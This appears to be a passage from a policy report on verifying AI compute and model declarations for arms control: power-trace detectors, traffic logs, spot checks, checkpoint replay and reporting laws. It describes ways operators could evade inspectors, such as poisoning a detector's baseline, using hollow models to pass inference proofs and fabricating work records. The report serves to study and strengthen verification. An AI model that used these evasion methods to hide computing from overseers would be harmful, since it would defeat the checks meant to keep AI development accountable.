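The first share is more than 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. Even the last row exceeds the EU threshold. The figures are for a different chip, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that measuring total energy use could not reliably reveal a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP on a cluster this large.

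The pattern of power use reveals more than the total. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a sensor to the supply of a single H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or doing declared inference. A program trained on these recordings raised an alarm whenever the pattern looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

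This is a good result, but the model was tiny, with 168 million weights, and the operator did not adapt its tactics to the detector. The method also depends on the operator running only declared work during the first recordings, which set the alarm level. Kimpson found that mixing about 90 seconds of training into these 28 minutes of recordings could make the detector miss one kind of hidden training entirely. The detector still raised no alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The test also covered only hidden training, and an undeclared model answering prompts might look much like a declared one.

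### Logs and spot checks

Inspectors could also have the data centre's traffic recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping everything that enters or leaves. On request, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounts for this traffic. The proposal doesn't cover computing at sites inspectors don't know about.

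To find omissions, inspectors should pick chips and minutes at random, rather than jobs from the operator's list, and ask what each chip was doing at that time. If a hidden run used a tenth of the chip time and inspectors always recognised a false answer, about 30 questions would give them a 95 per cent chance of catching it. They would need about 300 if the run used 1 per cent.

In practice, the operator would give a false answer, such as that the chip was working on a declared job. Inspectors could test this by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results, but that requires several things:

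- The job has to give exactly the same result each time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in tests on eight chips, and that one common way of splitting up a large model would suffer much more.
- Both sides need to trust the computers used for the rerun. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", because the operator has to hand over secret code and data.
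- The declared job must really have needed all the chip time charged to it. An operator could declare 1,000 chips for work that needed only 900. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research showing that an operator can cheaply pass proofs of inference by using a "hollow" model.
- Somebody outside the company has to witness the work as it happens. Otherwise, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn, the company could fabricate a consistent record of work that never took place.

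Spot checks on inference can be fast. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), sealing the full record of one calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the checker then opens a small part of it. A complete proof for a model with 7 billion weights took 388 seconds. Checks on training are less advanced. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, still lists evidence of a training run's compute use as a subject for future research. Chips could eventually count their own operations, but no working prototypes exist, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

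Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, of which four include cryptographic proofs of training and three include rerunning declared work. They expect monitoring of known data centres to remain possible even if the limits on computing fall. But the arithmetic above suggests that lower limits would make it harder to account for the computing done at those sites. If the limit fell to 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors of the example cluster would have to keep their error to about 1 per cent over 30 days, or 0.08 per cent over a year.

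### Why there is no balance for models

Inspectors can draw up a balance for plutonium or chips because each gram or chip is in only one place. If a state sells 1,000 chips, its stock falls by 1,000. But copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged and uses nothing up, so inspectors can't calculate how many copies should exist and compare that number with what they find.

A model is also quick to copy. One with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes in a common format, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Transferring it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 11 minutes.

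The copy doesn't need a large data centre either. To measure FlashProve's overhead, Anthropic ran the 400-billion-parameter Maverick on eight H100s in the usual way. Even the strictest rule mentioned earlier, monitoring every group of more than 16 H100s, would miss a site of that size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly concludes that, because inference needs so few chips, inspectors could have high confidence about what people do with models only if they monitored virtually all the relevant clusters.

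Fine-tuning a stolen model takes little computing as well. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would therefore take

6 × 405 billion × 100 million ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

At 40 per cent utilisation, 100 chips like those in the earlier example could do this in less than two hours. That is about a 400,000th of the computing used in the large training run, so it would not show up in chip-hour accounts. A developer can also use distillation, training a new model on the answers of an existing one. This can take more computing than fine-tuning but doesn't require access to the original weights.

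The most practical defence is to stop copies of a model's weights from leaving the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside closely monitored data centres and restricting how much data can pass in and out. They propose the restriction mainly to stop distant groups of chips from training together, which takes much more capacity than sending text. It would also slow theft, since copying 810 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second would take more than nine days. None of this would help with a copy made before the restrictions began.

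### Could there be archaeology for models?

Past production leaves a record in a reactor's graphite regardless of the operator's wishes. AI development also leaves traces, but the developer can delete most of them.

| Trace | What it might show | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of jobs and network traffic | Which work ran, and when | Detailed designs, but no full-scale test against a dishonest operator |
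| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Whether the declared procedure leads from one saved version to the next | Small-scale replay, and proofs about finished models with up to 13 billion weights |
| Recordings of power use | Whether chips were training a model | One H200 and a very small model |
| Patterns in a model's answers | Whether it learned from particular texts or from another model | Laboratory tests on models whose training was known |

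Checkpoints are the closest thing a training run has to a production record. An inspector could rerun the training between two checkpoints and see whether the first leads to the second. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that saving the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model after every step would fill 81 terabytes in 100 steps, so they propose keeping only the latest weights. To check earlier steps, inspectors would need occasional checkpoints and full details of how to repeat the run. Xia and colleagues class this kind of replay among the low-overhead methods that give statistical assurance but no cryptographic guarantee.

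Electricity bills may outlast the company's own files, because the utility also keeps copies. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, the 100,000 chips would use 72 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. A bill of that size would show that a large data centre had been busy, but not which model it had trained.

A finished model can retain evidence of its training data. If it predicts a passage unusually well, it may have seen that passage before. Liang and colleagues explain how a company could prove the result of this test without revealing the model's weights. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can also leave evidence if those answers carry a hidden statistical pattern. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a model on such answers and could detect the pattern in it even when only 5 per cent of its training text carried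 the pattern.

Such tests could help expose a model built from a declared one, but inspectors would need the suspect model or at least the ability to query it. They also can't estimate how much computing went into training from a model's weights, the way physicists can estimate neutron fluence from graphite. A very capable model probably took a lot of computing, but better methods or distillation could produce a similar one with less.

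### What the law requires companies to report

No international agreement requires states to declare their models. Existing reporting duties apply to companies, and according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, both the EU's computing threshold and a former American one relied on self-reporting. The American rule, a 2023 executive order that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ended in 2025.

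The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP or the company knows that it will. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported, request documents and evaluate the model. These powers would help it follow up a suspicion, but the Act does not provide for routine inspections of data centres to look for unreported runs.

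The Act mainly concerns models on the European market. A recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would be especially important to cover in an arms control agreement.

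Fine-tuned models can fall outside the reporting rules too. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning example above uses far less.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations but goes further on internal use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they propose. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per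 violation, but the Act does not provide for inspections to find undisclosed models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the Californian law. It requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Like California's office, it would receive reports about the models that companies disclose.

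A company might leave its internal models out of a declaration. The AViD summary reports that in early 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it might help attackers break into computers. Anthropic still announced the model. If a company kept such a model secret, a law triggered by public release would give it no reason to disclose the model.

### Employees and late disclosures

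An employee may be the only person able to report a model left out of a declaration. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though, as with hidden warheads, their effectiveness depends heavily on how many people know about the omission. A secret run on 100,000 chips would involve engineers, data-centre staff and managers, while one person could copy an existing model.

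California forbids developers to punish employees who report a serious danger or a breach of its AI law, and requires large developers to offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. These protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who noticed an unexplained job running on the chips might not qualify for them, though California's general labour law also protects employees who report violations. In the EU, the AI Office has accepted confidential reports since November 2025, and the general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

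Legal protection may not be enough if employees are afraid to use it. Baker and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 that leading AI companies had suppressed whistleblowers.

Companies have already published safety information late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without an equivalent document, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither release broke the laws described above, which were not yet in force. Outsiders noticed the missing documents because they could already use the models, which they could not have done if the companies had kept the models internal.
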